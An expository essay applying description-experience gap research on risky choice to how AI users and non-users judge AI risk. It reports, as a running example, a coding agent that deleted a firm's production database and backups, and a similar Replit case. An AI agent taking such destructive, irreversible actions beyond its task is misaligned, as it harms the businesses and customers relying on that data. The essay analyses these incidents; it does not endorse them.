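# How using AI, rather than reading about it, changes people's judgments of its risk

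## What is being compared: use, description and judgments of risk

People learn about the risks of AI by using it and seeing what happens, or by reading, hearing and watching what others report. Psychologists call the first experience and the second description. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, reviewed research on gambles, medicine and natural hazards, and concluded that people can respond quite differently to the same risk depending on how they learned about it.

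About half of US adults now have direct experience of AI chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 24% used chatbots daily, 25% used them less often and 51% did not use them at all. The division between users and non-users is not a clean one, because six adults in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least one in ten reads AI output without using a chatbot.

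### Two people judging one system

Suppose a programmer has worked every day for six months with an AI coding agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps on its own, running commands as it goes. A manager at the same company has never opened the agent but has read an incident report about PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database that PocketOS's customers depended on, along with its backups. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, the agent was working in a staging environment, which is a copy of the system for testing, and used an access token with broad permissions. The firm's founder, Jeremy Crane, gives the same outline in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, saying that a single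 call to the cloud provider deleted everything and that the outage lasted thirty hours.

The programmer knows which tasks the agent finishes without help, how often its code fails the tests, and what a bad answer tends to look like before anyone runs it. The manager doesn't know these things, but does know that such an agent can delete a company's records in seconds if it has the wrong permissions. The programmer may never have thought of this during six months of smooth work.

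Neither the programmer nor the manager knows how often such disasters happen. The programmer has seen a few thousand tasks without one, while the manager knows of one but not how many tasks went well. A second report would not help the manager much. Fortune (2025) covered an earlier case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted data from a production database, but a reader who knows about both cases still cannot tell whether they came out of ten thousand sessions or a billion.

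The manager's beliefs also depend on which report they read. According to Computing's article, the deletion wiped out months of data. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention any recovery. The manager would learn only from the AI Incident Database that the cloud provider, Railway, helped to recover data and then patched its safeguards.

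### Experience, description and the cases between

*Experience and description* (Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga, 2018) defines description as a "full or partial symbolic summary representation of a situation" and experience as an understanding reached by interacting with the environment. With AI, experience is what a person learns by using a system and seeing the outcomes one at a time. Description is information about a risk in words, numbers or pictures, which a person can take in without living through the outcomes. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) gives reading about a medicine's side effects as an everyday example of description and beta-testing software as one of experience. The description-experience gap is the difference between the choices people make from stated odds and the choices they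 make from outcomes they have sampled.

Whoever writes a description decides what to include and may have a stake in the matter, but a description can cover events that are very unlikely or that nobody has lived through. Experience needs no author and carries immediate authority for the person who has it. Hertwig and colleagues add that people find it hard not to learn from experience, but also hard to learn from something that could have happened and did not, because they can only imagine it.

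Use and description can be treated as two ends of a continuum, and much of what people know about AI comes from somewhere between them. Someone who watches a demonstration sees real outcomes in sequence, as a user does, but the presenter has picked the tasks and may have rehearsed them. This matters because people usually learn better when they choose which examples they see. A transcript of an AI agent's session preserves the order of events, including when things went wrong, but it is still a description, and the reader usually has it only because somebody thought the session was worth sharing.

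A colleague's story is harder to classify. It counts as description under Hertwig and colleagues' definition, which includes stories and testimony once they are expressed. But its effect may be closer to that of experience, because people respond more strongly to what happens to their own group than to what happens to strangers. Similarly, according to a Technische Universität München summary of research by the psychologist Thorsten Pachur, deaths in people's own social circle mattered more to their judgments of mortality risks than media coverage did. Hertwig and Wulff leave open how far such vicarious experience shares the properties of personal experience.

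An incident report also differs from the descriptions that psychologists use in the laboratory. *The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) explains that experimenters who study decisions from description give people complete information about their options as summary statistics. The manager who read about PocketOS got no statistics. Findings about how people treat a stated 1% chance may therefore not apply to a vivid account without odds.

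Because many people have both kinds of knowledge, Hertwig and Wulff distinguish four states: description only, experience only, both, and neither. The manager has only description, while the programmer has only experience until someone forwards the PocketOS report, which adds a warning after months of safe use. When a developer releases a system with an ability that no earlier system had, everyone may begin with neither.

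### Perceived capability and perceived risk

**Perceived capability** is what a person believes an AI system can do. **Perceived risk** is how likely and severe they believe the harms from AI to be. The two are easy to confuse because users learn directly what a system can do and may take its capability as evidence about its safety.

A rise in perceived capability can push perceived risk either way. If the programmer comes to believe that the agent can restructure a whole database unaided, they may conclude that it makes fewer mistakes and is therefore safer. But a more capable agent can also do more damage, and people will trust it with more. If its error rate falls from one task in 100 to one in 1,000, but users give it tasks with twenty times as much at stake, the expected loss per task doubles.

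The PocketOS case can be attributed both to the agent's limits and to its abilities. The AI Incident Database automatically classified it under "lack of capability or robustness", and a better agent might well have recognised that it was about to delete live data. But an agent that could not operate a cloud provider's interface could not have deleted anything.

Perceived capability also has several parts, which can change in different directions. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares researchers' views before and after they worked with generative AI on research design. Their average rating of its helpfulness rose from 3.250 to 3.567 and their trust in its recommendations from 2.733 to 2.929, but the effort and speed they experienced fell short of what they had expected. These changes are small and descriptive, but they show why the claim that "users think more highly of AI" is too vague to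 test.

Enthusiasm for AI is a poor guide to how risky a person thinks it is, because someone may see AI as both highly beneficial and highly dangerous. For this reason, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, measured the two separately, with four questions about AI's benefits to society and four about its risks. A programmer who grows fonder of an AI agent may be no less worried about it.

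### Probability, severity and who bears the harm

Perceived risk has two parts, the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) adapts this definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The simplest way to combine the two parts is to multiply them. A 1-in-100 chance of losing $100 and a 1-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million then count as the same risk, since both have an expected loss of $1.

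Kasperson et al. (1988) pointed out that the public's conception of risk includes much more than the probability of harm multiplied by its magnitude. It also includes whether exposure is voluntary, whether a person can influence the outcome, how familiar the hazard is, and whether it could be catastrophic. This complicates any comparison between users and non-users, because using a system makes it familiar and gives a sense of control over it. A user may therefore feel less concern than a non-user even if both hold the same beliefs about how likely and how severe the harm is.

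According to *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), most studies of perceived AI risk use one general rating, on a scale such as "not risky" to "risky", and do not measure the reasons for the answer. If users give lower ratings, these studies cannot show whether they think failures are less likely or less harmful, or are simply used to the technology.

**Personal risk**, the harm a person expects for themselves, also differs from **societal risk**, the harm they expect for people in general. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of US adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. Fischhoff et al. used a more exact measure from a national survey in November 2001, in which Americans estimated the probability of eight risk-related events over the following year, both for themselves and for the "average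 American". In a random sample, the average of the personal estimates should match the estimate for the average person, so a gap between them is a sign of error. The gap in the AI survey does not imply error, because some feared harms from AI, such as the breakdown of democratic institutions, fall on a society as a whole, and a respondent can expect them without expecting much change in their own life.

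Using AI and reading about it may also affect different judgments. According to the impersonal impact hypothesis, from research on mass media, news reports mainly change how serious people think a problem is for society and have little effect on how they judge their own risk. If this is true of AI, the PocketOS report may make the manager more worried about companies in general but no more worried about their own. The programmer's experience has the opposite limitation. It covers only harms the programmer would notice, which may not include harms to those who weren't using the agent, such as the car-rental businesses that lost their bookings.

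### The argument and what would count against it

The claim that use misleads people about AI's dangers rests on four premises:

1. People who use AI see a small and mostly harmless sample of what it does.
2. They give that sample more weight than they give to reports.
3. Severe failures are rare, and are usually missing from the sample.
4. Users therefore judge severe failures too lightly.

Premise 4, which is also the conclusion, needs its own evidence because other things users learn could offset the effect of the first three premises.

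The idea that users see a mostly harmless sample would be wrong if they regularly encountered serious harm. They certainly encounter errors. In Li and colleagues' survey of 960 US adults, participants were widely aware of failures in a system's output, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but often unaware of failures earlier in development, such as a developer's careless data collection. So the sample is narrow as well as small, and more use would not necessarily widen it. Evidence that users pool what they see would count more strongly against the idea, because a thousand programmers who tell one another about every failure have, in effect, a sample a thousand times larger than one programmer's.

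To test whether people weigh their own use more heavily than reports, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use a system and others to read about it, then compare how far their judgments moved. If reading changed judgments as much as use did, and for as long, the idea that use weighs more would be wrong. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes the reading half of such a design, with no group that uses the system. Participants read a packet of texts about AI, and one condition uses openly risk-oriented material to check whether a single reading session can produce a detectable shift in their views. Timing would matter too, since Hertwig and Wulff report that people give a warning more weight when it comes at the start than when it follows a run of safe experiences.

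Whether most users have seen a severe failure depends partly on how rare such failures are and how many tasks each user gives the AI. If a failure has probability *p* on each task, and tasks are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Hertwig and Wulff apply this reasoning to a vaccine that causes a seizure in two of every 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give 3,466 doses for an even chance of seeing one case, and 23,024 doses for a 99% chance. Suppose that a coding agent destroyed data at the same rate, once in 5,000 tasks. A programmer who gave it twenty tasks each working day would complete about 2,500 in six months and would have a 61% chance of seeing no such failure. At one in 100,000 tasks, the chance of seeing none would be about 98%. The premise that most users have seen no severe failure therefore holds for very rare failures but is doubtful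 for moderately rare ones among heavy users. Records showing that ordinary users typically meet a severe failure within a year or two would refute it.

The claim that users judge severe failures *too* lightly is the hardest to test, because it requires comparing users' estimates with the measured rate of failure. Showing that users worry less than non-users is not enough. Hertwig and Wulff report that people who choose from stated odds tend to act as if rare events were more likely than they are, so a user who worries less than a reader may be closer to the truth. Evidence that users' estimates match or exceed the measured rate would count against the claim.

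Some users will instead overestimate the risk. Hertwig and Wulff describe a hot-stove effect, in which someone who has suffered a very bad outcome avoids the activity afterwards, as if it were more dangerous than it is. Crane's months of experience with AI agents now include such an outcome, the deletion of a company database. The effect can fade. In one study that Hertwig and Wulff cite, young drivers drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe collision, but their risky driving partly returned in the third month.

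The available evidence on users' worries is only indirectly relevant. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reported a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. This seems to count against the idea that use makes people less worried, but the finding compares countries, not users with non-users, and fear for the future is not an estimate of how often an agent will delete a database. Evidence about behaviour is more relevant, but mixed. Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, covered in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step, as the argument would predict. They also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual.

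## Choices from stated odds and choices from sampled outcomes

Psychologists have studied the description–experience gap mainly with gambles for small sums of money. A typical problem offers a choice between a certain $3 and a gamble with an 80% chance of $4 and a 20% chance of nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value, which is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability (0.8 × $4 + 0.2 × $0 = $3.20). Researchers usually call an event rare if its probability is 20% or less, so their rare events are far more common than the deletion of a company's database.

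### Three ways to present a gamble

Experimenters can show people the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a screen and ask for one choice, usually without showing what the choice earned. They can instead show two unmarked buttons and let people press each one as often as they like. Each press shows one outcome, so four presses might show $4, $4, $0 and $4. People win or lose money only on the single choice they make after they stop sampling. Experimenters can also make every press count, so that people win or lose money while they are still learning which outcomes each button gives.

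In this last design, repeated choice with feedback, people see either only what the chosen button paid (partial feedback) or also what the other button would have paid (full feedback). *Description- versus experience-based choice*, which compares the designs, gives 400 choices as a typical length. Under partial feedback, people have to weigh learning against earning, because each press spent exploring a doubtful button may cost them money. People who sample freely don't face this trade-off.

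Someone who tries an AI agent on a few throwaway tasks before deciding whether to adopt it is much like a free sampler. A programmer who already relies on the agent is closer to someone who gets partial feedback, because the tasks are real and the programmer sees how the agent did them but not how they would have gone by hand.

When people choose from stated odds, prospect theory, published by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, predicts that they will give rare events too much weight. The theory multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. A decision weight is not a belief. Someone can know that the chance of a loss is 1% and still choose as if it were higher. Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, give the later version of the formula, in which a loss with probability *p* has the weight

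*w*(*p*) = *p*^δ / (*p*^δ + (1 − *p*)^δ)^(1/δ)

Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of δ was 0.69. With that value, a 1% chance of a loss has a weight of about 4%, and a 10% chance has a weight of about 17%.

### The first experiments

In 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev reported a study in which people pressed buttons repeatedly and saw the payoffs. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues write in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that 63% chose an 80% chance of $4 over a certain $3. Only 20% had done so in Kahneman and Tversky's study, where people read the odds.

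Neither a general taste for risk nor a tendency to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses explains Barron and Erev's results. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) lists four more of Barron and Erev's problems. People chose a 10% chance of winning 32 points over a certain 3 points in 28% of trials, and a 10% chance of losing 32 over a certain loss of 3 in 60%. But they took more risk with gains than with losses when the chance was 90%, choosing a 90% chance of winning 10 over a certain 9 in 56% of trials and a 90% chance of losing 10 over a certain loss of 9 in 37%.

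Underweighting of rare events fits all four results. It makes a 10% chance of winning 32 less tempting and a 10% chance of losing 32 less frightening. In the other two problems, the rare event is a 10% chance of zero, which is worse than winning 10 but better than losing 10. People who underweight that chance will take the gamble for gains and avoid it for losses.

Barron and Erev's participants had learned from outcomes, but they had also chosen hundreds of times, and either difference might have produced the result. In 2004, Hertwig and colleagues separated the two by letting people sample outcomes freely and then choose once. They had 50 students at the Technion in Haifa read the odds and another 50 sample. Each student answered three of six problems, so 25 people in each group faced each problem. Each point was worth two cents. The table shows how many people chose the option that contained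 the rare event.

| Option with the rare event | Alternative | Rare event | Chose it from stated odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | Winning nothing (20%) | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing 32 (10%) | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | Losing nothing (20%) | 72% | 44% |
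| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | Winning 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

More people took the option after sampling than after reading the odds when the rare event was bad, and fewer did when it was good. The difference averaged 36 percentage points and was statistically significant in every row except the second. The choices after sampling also closely matched those in Barron and Erev's experiment (a correlation of 0.93), so the effect does not depend on choosing repeatedly.

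The third row most resembles a decision about a severe failure. Accepting a certain loss of 3 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 32 is like taking a precaution against a disaster. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled outcomes.

### Why most small samples are reassuring

The students drew a median of only 15 samples per problem, or about seven from each button. Eighteen of the 25 students who sampled the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32 never saw a 32.

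Participants' choices depended heavily on the outcomes they had seen. In the problem with a 10% chance of losing 32, twelve people saw the loss less than 10% of the time, and all twelve chose the gamble. Only six of the other thirteen did.

The same arithmetic applies to failures of an AI system. Suppose that each use has a 1% chance of failure, independent of the others. Of 1,000 people who each use the system 50 times, about 605 (1,000 × 0.99^50) see no failure, 306 see one and 89 see two or more. One failure in 50 uses is a rate of 2%, so each person observes either no failures or a failure rate at least twice the true one.

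The average across users is still correct. About 39.5% of users see a failure, and they observe an average failure rate of about 2.5%, which brings the overall average back to 1%. But if each user decides alone, about six in ten rely on a record that is too reassuring.

This majority depends on the numbers, as the next table shows. The last row uses Hertwig and colleagues' own illustration.

| Chance of failure per use | Uses per person | See too low a rate | See the true rate | See too high a rate |
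|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 10% | 7 | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| 10% | 20 | 39% | 29% | 32% |

If the probability of failure is 10% and each person draws seven outcomes, 48% of people see no failure. The other 52% see at least one in seven, or 14%, so a slim majority has a sample that overstates the risk. Wulff and colleagues therefore overstate the pattern when they write that in any finite sample the majority of people will meet a rare event less often than expected. A majority will see no failures only if the number of uses is below about 0.69 divided by the probability of failure, which allows up to 68 uses for a 1% failure and six for a 10% failure.

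The median number of draws explains only part of why 18 students never saw a 32. If all 25 had drawn exactly seven times from that button, about twelve would have missed it. Students who drew fewer than seven times were more likely to miss it, and chance may have added a few more.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and this can make the typical record even more reassuring. Suppose that a fifth of users do a kind of work on which the system fails 5% of the time, and that it never fails for anyone else. The overall failure rate is still 1%, but about 82% of users see no failure in 50 uses. This group includes the four-fifths who could not have seen one and a few of the rest who were lucky. Further use would not reveal the risk to those four-fifths, whose clean records are accurate for their own work but not for other people's.

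### Whether sampling error is the whole explanation

Misleading small samples may be enough to explain the gap. People could treat rare events the same way after reading and after sampling, and choose differently only because the frequencies they sampled differ from the stated odds. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued this in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, using Hertwig and colleagues' data.

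They pointed out that a person's choice can fail to reflect the true probability for three reasons. The sample the person sees may differ from the true probability, and the person may misjudge what was in the sample or give the judged probability too much or too little weight. Only the last two are psychological, since the first is statistical sampling error.

Fox and Hadar then found that prospect theory correctly predicted 63% of choices by students who had read the odds. For students who had sampled, it predicted only 27% of choices when Fox and Hadar used the true probabilities, but 69% when they used the frequencies each student had seen. Hau and colleagues repeated the latter calculation and got 67%. In a replication at Ben-Gurion University, 46 students also estimated the probabilities of the outcomes after sampling. The median correlation between their estimates and the frequencies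 they had seen was 0.97, and prospect theory correctly predicted 63% of choices from these estimates.

The 69% figure is weaker evidence for prospect theory than it looks, because small samples make many choices easy. Fox and Hadar's example is the choice between a 2.5% chance of 32 and a 25% chance of 3. If 100 people draw eight times from each, about 73 will see only zeros from the first option and at least one 3 from the second. Almost any theory predicts that these people will choose the second option. The result shows that people respond to their samples, but it is little evidence of how much weight they give to a rare event they have seen.

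Larger samples reduce sampling error, so they should shrink the gap if sampling error is its only cause. Hau and colleagues ran the six problems again with students in Basel. When the students could sample as they liked for small sums, they drew a median of 11 times per problem and never saw the rare event in half of the trials. Their choices differed from those of people who had read the odds by an average of 27 percentage points. When the stakes were ten times higher, the median rose to 33 draws, the students missed the rare event in 25% of trials, and the gap was 13 points. Another group, who had to draw 100 times, missed the rare event in only 10% of trials, but the gap was 17 points.

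Hau and colleagues concluded that more experience reduces the gap but does not close it. However, they compared all three groups with the same 110 people, who read the odds in a separate web-based study with a different payment scheme. These differences might explain some of the remaining gap.

The result for rare, large losses is also less clear than the average. In the problem with a 10% chance of losing 32, the gap was 26 points with small samples, one point at the higher stakes and seven points after 100 draws. The last two gaps were not statistically significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, this problem is the closest to a severe failure, and most of the gap disappeared when people sampled enough. Few users can get that much experience with a real risk of disaster, though a computer can simulate the draws.

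In *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, Hadar and Fox (2009) proposed that much of the gap comes from differences in what people know to be possible. Someone who reads "10% chance of losing 32, otherwise nothing" knows every possible outcome, while someone who has only drawn seven zeros does not know that a loss of 32 exists. The manager and the programmer from the PocketOS example also differ in what they know to be possible. Hadar and Fox also found the gap less robust than researchers had assumed.

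Other researchers tried to eliminate sampling error. Some arranged the draws so each sample exactly matched the true probabilities. Others "yoked" the two groups by turning one person's sample into the stated odds for another. Wulff and colleagues collected eleven results from studies that reduced or eliminated sampling error in such ways. The gaps ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 percentage points, with a weighted average of 14.8.

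These methods have side effects. Yoking, for example, can produce a described choice between "0 for certain" and "3 for certain", which everyone answers the same way whether they read it or sample it. Wulff and colleagues therefore searched a large body of earlier data for trials in which people happened to see frequencies within 10% of the true ones. They found 3,681 such trials, enough to analyse six problems separately. A gap in the expected direction remained in five of the six. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, also argue that sampling error does not fully explain underweighting.

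Sampling error is therefore the largest known cause of the gap, but probably not the only one. Even a gap caused entirely by sampling error would matter for AI, because users have seen few severe failures. Giving users accurate frequencies might correct sampling error, but people who already know the right frequencies and give them too little weight would need some other remedy.

### Recency and the weighting of probabilities

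People may also neglect rare events because of recency, the tendency to give late outcomes more weight than early ones. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes, so someone who relies on those will neglect it even after long use. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws in half and predicted the final choice from the average payoffs in each half. The first half predicted 59% of choices and the second half 75%.

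Later studies disagreed about whether recent outcomes influence choices more than early ones. Wulff and colleagues found that, across these studies, recent outcomes predicted choices better than early ones when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. This is hard to explain if people simply forget early outcomes, because the fixed samples were longer on average and should have caused more forgetting.

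When people are free to stop, they may instead update their opinion of each button after every draw, or they may stop because of what they have just seen. Someone trying out an AI agent might see one impressive result, end the trial and adopt the agent. The last result would then predict the decision because it led the person to stop, even if they remembered all the earlier results. Wulff and colleagues note that stopping this way cannot by itself produce underweighting.

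The effect of one rare event also changes over time. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), which compares language models with people, describes a "wavy" pattern that Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) found in human choices. People's sensitivity to a rare event falls after it happens, usually reaching its lowest point after three trials. It then rises, as if people thought another was due, peaks about 12 to 15 trials after the event, and falls again. Users' caution just after an incident may therefore differ from their caution a dozen tasks later.

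Probability weighting is harder to measure, partly because "underweighting" can mean giving an event too little weight for its true probability or for how often a person saw it. People who have seen no failures in 50 uses will act as if a failure were less likely than its true 1%, even if they give exactly the right weight to what they saw. To show that experience changes the weighting itself, researchers have to compare people's choices with the frequencies those people saw.

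Studies that did this produced conflicting results. Of the analyses Wulff and colleagues list, twelve found underweighting and fourteen found overweighting. Three found overweighting that was weaker than in choices from stated odds, one found that people weighted probabilities almost accurately, and two were inconclusive. The studies used different sampling methods and different ways of estimating the weights, and Wulff and colleagues thought they were too varied to average.

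People may choose without using probabilities, by averaging the outcomes they drew from each button and picking the button with the higher average. This rule is known as the natural-mean heuristic. Among people who had not seen every possible outcome, a median of 89% of choices went to the button with the higher average in their sample, compared with 66% among people who had seen every outcome. Among those who read the odds, only 55% of choices went to the option with the higher expected value. People who use this rule have no bias against rare events, but they ignore any event missing from their sample.

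### How large the gap is

Wulff and colleagues pooled 80 data sets on free sampling, in which 4,400 people made 45,239 choices, and compared them with 31,353 choices from stated odds. The two kinds of choice differed by 9.7 percentage points in how often people picked the option they would prefer if they underweighted the rare event, and by 13.4 points in how often they picked the option that prospect theory predicts from the true odds. Both differences are much smaller than the 36 points in the 2004 experiment.

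The gap was about 20 points when one option was risky and the other had a certain outcome, but about 7.5 points when both were risky. It was probably smaller in the second case because both options could contain rare events, and the effects of neglecting them can cancel out. When one option was certain, the gap also grew as the rare event became rarer. This suggests that the gap would not vanish for events much rarer than those used in the laboratory, although it does not show how large it would be for a one-in-100,000 failure.

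Some decisions about AI are between a nearly certain outcome and a gamble, and others are between two gambles. Requiring a person to approve every command takes a predictable amount of time, and turning approval off is a gamble that usually saves that time. Choosing between an AI agent and a human database administrator is a choice between two gambles, because administrators also delete things by accident. If people neglect rare disasters on both sides, experience won't necessarily lead them to favour the agent. An estimate of 20 points would then be too high, even if gambles were otherwise a good model of AI use.

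The gap was also smaller in later problems than in earlier ones, so with practice people may become better at sampling or at judging what they might have missed. Paying people according to their choices did not clearly change the gap.

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, wrote that there was clear evidence of some form of gap but that its causes and exact nature were still unclear. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, examined choices in which people had read about one option and sampled the other. They found that people's evaluation of an option depended on how they had learned about the alternative. The usual experiments, in which people learn about both options in the same way, may therefore not predict how a company will choose between an AI agent it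 has used for months and a competing one it has only read about.

### Estimating a rare event and acting on it

All these experiments measure choices, which do not always match perceived risk. Barron and Yechiam compared the two by asking the same people to choose and to estimate the risk.

In the main experiment, 24 Technion students chose 100 times between two buttons. One always lost 3 points, and the other had a 15% chance of losing 20, so both had an expected loss of 3 points. The students saw the outcomes of both buttons after every choice, and from round 51 they also estimated the chance that the 20-point loss would come up next. Their average estimate was 27%, although they had seen the loss in only about 16% of rounds. Yet they chose the risky button in 80% of the rounds from 51 on. By their average estimate, that button had an expected loss of 5.4 points, compared with 3 for the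 safe one.

The same student often both overestimated the chance of the loss and chose as if it were less likely than it was. This was true of 15 of the 24 students, and none showed the reverse pattern. In a second experiment with 40 students and 400 rounds, the average estimate was 22% for an event with a 15% chance, and the students chose the risky option in 81% of the later rounds. In a third experiment, the rare event was a large win. People again overestimated its probability, but they chose the option that offered it only 23% of the time.

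Barron and Yechiam explain the combination of high estimates and risky choices by memory and small samples. A rare loss comes easily to mind when people are asked about it, which raises their estimate, but they may base their choices on only a few past rounds. Suppose a student recalls one past round at random and chooses the button that did better in it. The risky button did better in 85% of rounds, so the student will choose it 85% of the time. A student who recalls two rounds will choose it about 72% of the time. The observed 80% lies between these figures, and neither calculation uses the student's own estimate of the probability.

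In the second experiment, students who gave higher estimates tended to choose the risky option less often, with a correlation of −0.48. A survey of users' estimates might therefore correctly show which users are more cautious but still overstate or understate how cautious they are.

In the main experiment, students chose the risky button less often after a loss, even though they thought another loss was less likely. They chose it 77% of the time after a round without the loss and 56% of the time after a loss, while their estimates of the chance of another loss fell from 28% to 18%.

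Barron and Yechiam found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they asked 85 Israeli students about suicide bombings during the preceding two years. Students asked about their behaviour reported more caution the day after a fatal attack (3.56 on a five-point scale) than after a day without one (2.58). Students asked about probability thought another attack was less likely after a fatal attack (2.21) than after a day without one (3.52). In fact, attacks had been almost twice as common on days that followed an attack as on other days, although the difference was only marginally significant.

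Given these results, the gambling experiments support the claim that AI users will act as if severe failures were less likely than they are, but do not show that users believe this. A programmer who lets an agent run without approving each command may still give a high number when asked how often agents delete data. A company may tighten an agent's permissions after an incident even though its staff think a second incident is unlikely.

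People may also overestimate only the events they have seen. In the main experiment, Barron and Yechiam's students had seen the 20-point loss ten times before they first estimated its probability, and the loss was named in the question. Hau and colleagues also found that people slightly overestimated small probabilities, but they analysed only the estimates of people who had seen more than one outcome from a button. Someone who has seen only success may not think of the failure. If an interviewer asks that person about deleted databases, the person learns from the question that deletion is possible, and may give a higher estimate than they ever held while working.

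## When personal experience and reports disagree

In the gambling experiments, people either read the odds or sampled outcomes themselves. Most AI users have both reports and some experience of their own. A programmer who has used a coding agent safely for six months may read about PocketOS and have to decide how much that one report should count against thousands of tasks that went well.

### Own outcomes and other people's

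People usually know more about what happened to them than about what happened to others, which is a good reason to give their own outcomes more weight. *The tree of experience in the forest of information* (Simonsohn, Karlsson and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people still give their own outcomes more weight when they know just as much about other people's.

In the first experiment, 72 students at Göteborg University played a game in groups of four, with three groups in each session. Each player picked a number from 1 to 7. Players earned more when the lowest number in their group was high, but less if their own number was far above it. If all four picked 7, each earned 130 Swedish crowns, while someone who picked 7 when another player picked 1 earned only 10. Players therefore had a reason to predict how low the others would go. After each round, the students saw the numbers picked by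 all twelve people in the session, and the computer shuffled everyone into new groups. This made the choices of the eight people in the other groups as useful for predicting the next round as those of a student's three partners.

The students nevertheless responded about twice as strongly to their own partners as to other players. Simonsohn and colleagues give an example in which one player picks 1 and the other eleven pick 7. If everyone repeats their choice, each of the eleven has a 27% chance of being grouped with the low player in the next round. If players give their own partners double weight, the three who just played with the low player act as if the chance were 40%, and the other eight as if it were 21%. Most players are then too confident and a few are too cautious, much as when people rely on small samples of a rare event.

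The researchers calculated that a student who weighted all the choices equally could have expected to earn about 82 crowns, but students actually averaged 73. The extra weight they placed on partners did not decrease over the ten rounds.

The students might have paid less attention to the other groups. To check this, the researchers had 54 people at MIT play a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Players' choices depended on what their last partner had done, and the choices of the other pairs had no significant effect. Yet players later recalled how often people had cooperated almost as accurately for the whole room (off by 12.3% on average) as for their own partners (11.5%). In a third experiment, players wrote down everyone's choices after each round, and the result was the same.

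The prisoner's dilemma is weaker evidence about beliefs than the number game, because a player whose partner has just defected may cooperate less without expecting the next partner to be any worse. Simonsohn and colleagues suspected that emotions caused the difference. The outcomes in the game were also common, and players saw other people's choices directly, whereas the programmer would be reading someone's account of PocketOS.

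Giving personal experience more weight does not mean learning more from it. Simonsohn and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Andrew Schotter and Antonio Merlo in which some people practised a task while others watched. When everyone then did a similar task for higher stakes, the watchers did better. Schotter and Merlo suggested that those who practised had attended only to what they earned, while the watchers had also thought about what other choices would have earned.

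Simonsohn and colleagues also cite a study that found that after Enron collapsed and Global Crossing and Kmart ran into trouble, US workers at other firms barely changed how much they invested in their own employer's stock. A company that reads about PocketOS and leaves its agents' permissions unchanged would be acting similarly, although the workers' inaction may partly reflect that many people rarely adjust their retirement accounts for any reason.

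### Warnings that arrive after safe experience

The PocketOS report would reach the programmer after six months of safe use. In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) examined whether a warning has less effect when it comes late. Participants chose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15 instead. Some participants learned about the possible loss before they started. The others learned about it after 50 choices and were told that it had been there from the beginning.

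Both groups therefore had the same warning during the last 50 choices. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the order in which people receive the same information should not affect their final beliefs.

The timing of the warning affected what people chose. In the first experiment, with 62 participants, those warned late pressed the risky button 19% more often during the last 50 choices than those warned early, though the difference was only marginally significant. The early group had also seen fewer 13-cent payments, because they had pressed the risky button less. A second experiment, with 67 participants, removed this difference in what the groups saw by showing what both buttons paid each time. The late group chose the risky button 80% of the time, and the early group 53%.

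In these two experiments, the researchers excluded the few people who saw the $15 loss, and excluding them might have distorted the comparison. So they ran a third experiment with 46 people in which any loss came only at the end, which let them keep everyone. The late group took the risk in 71% of the last 50 choices and the early group in 46%.

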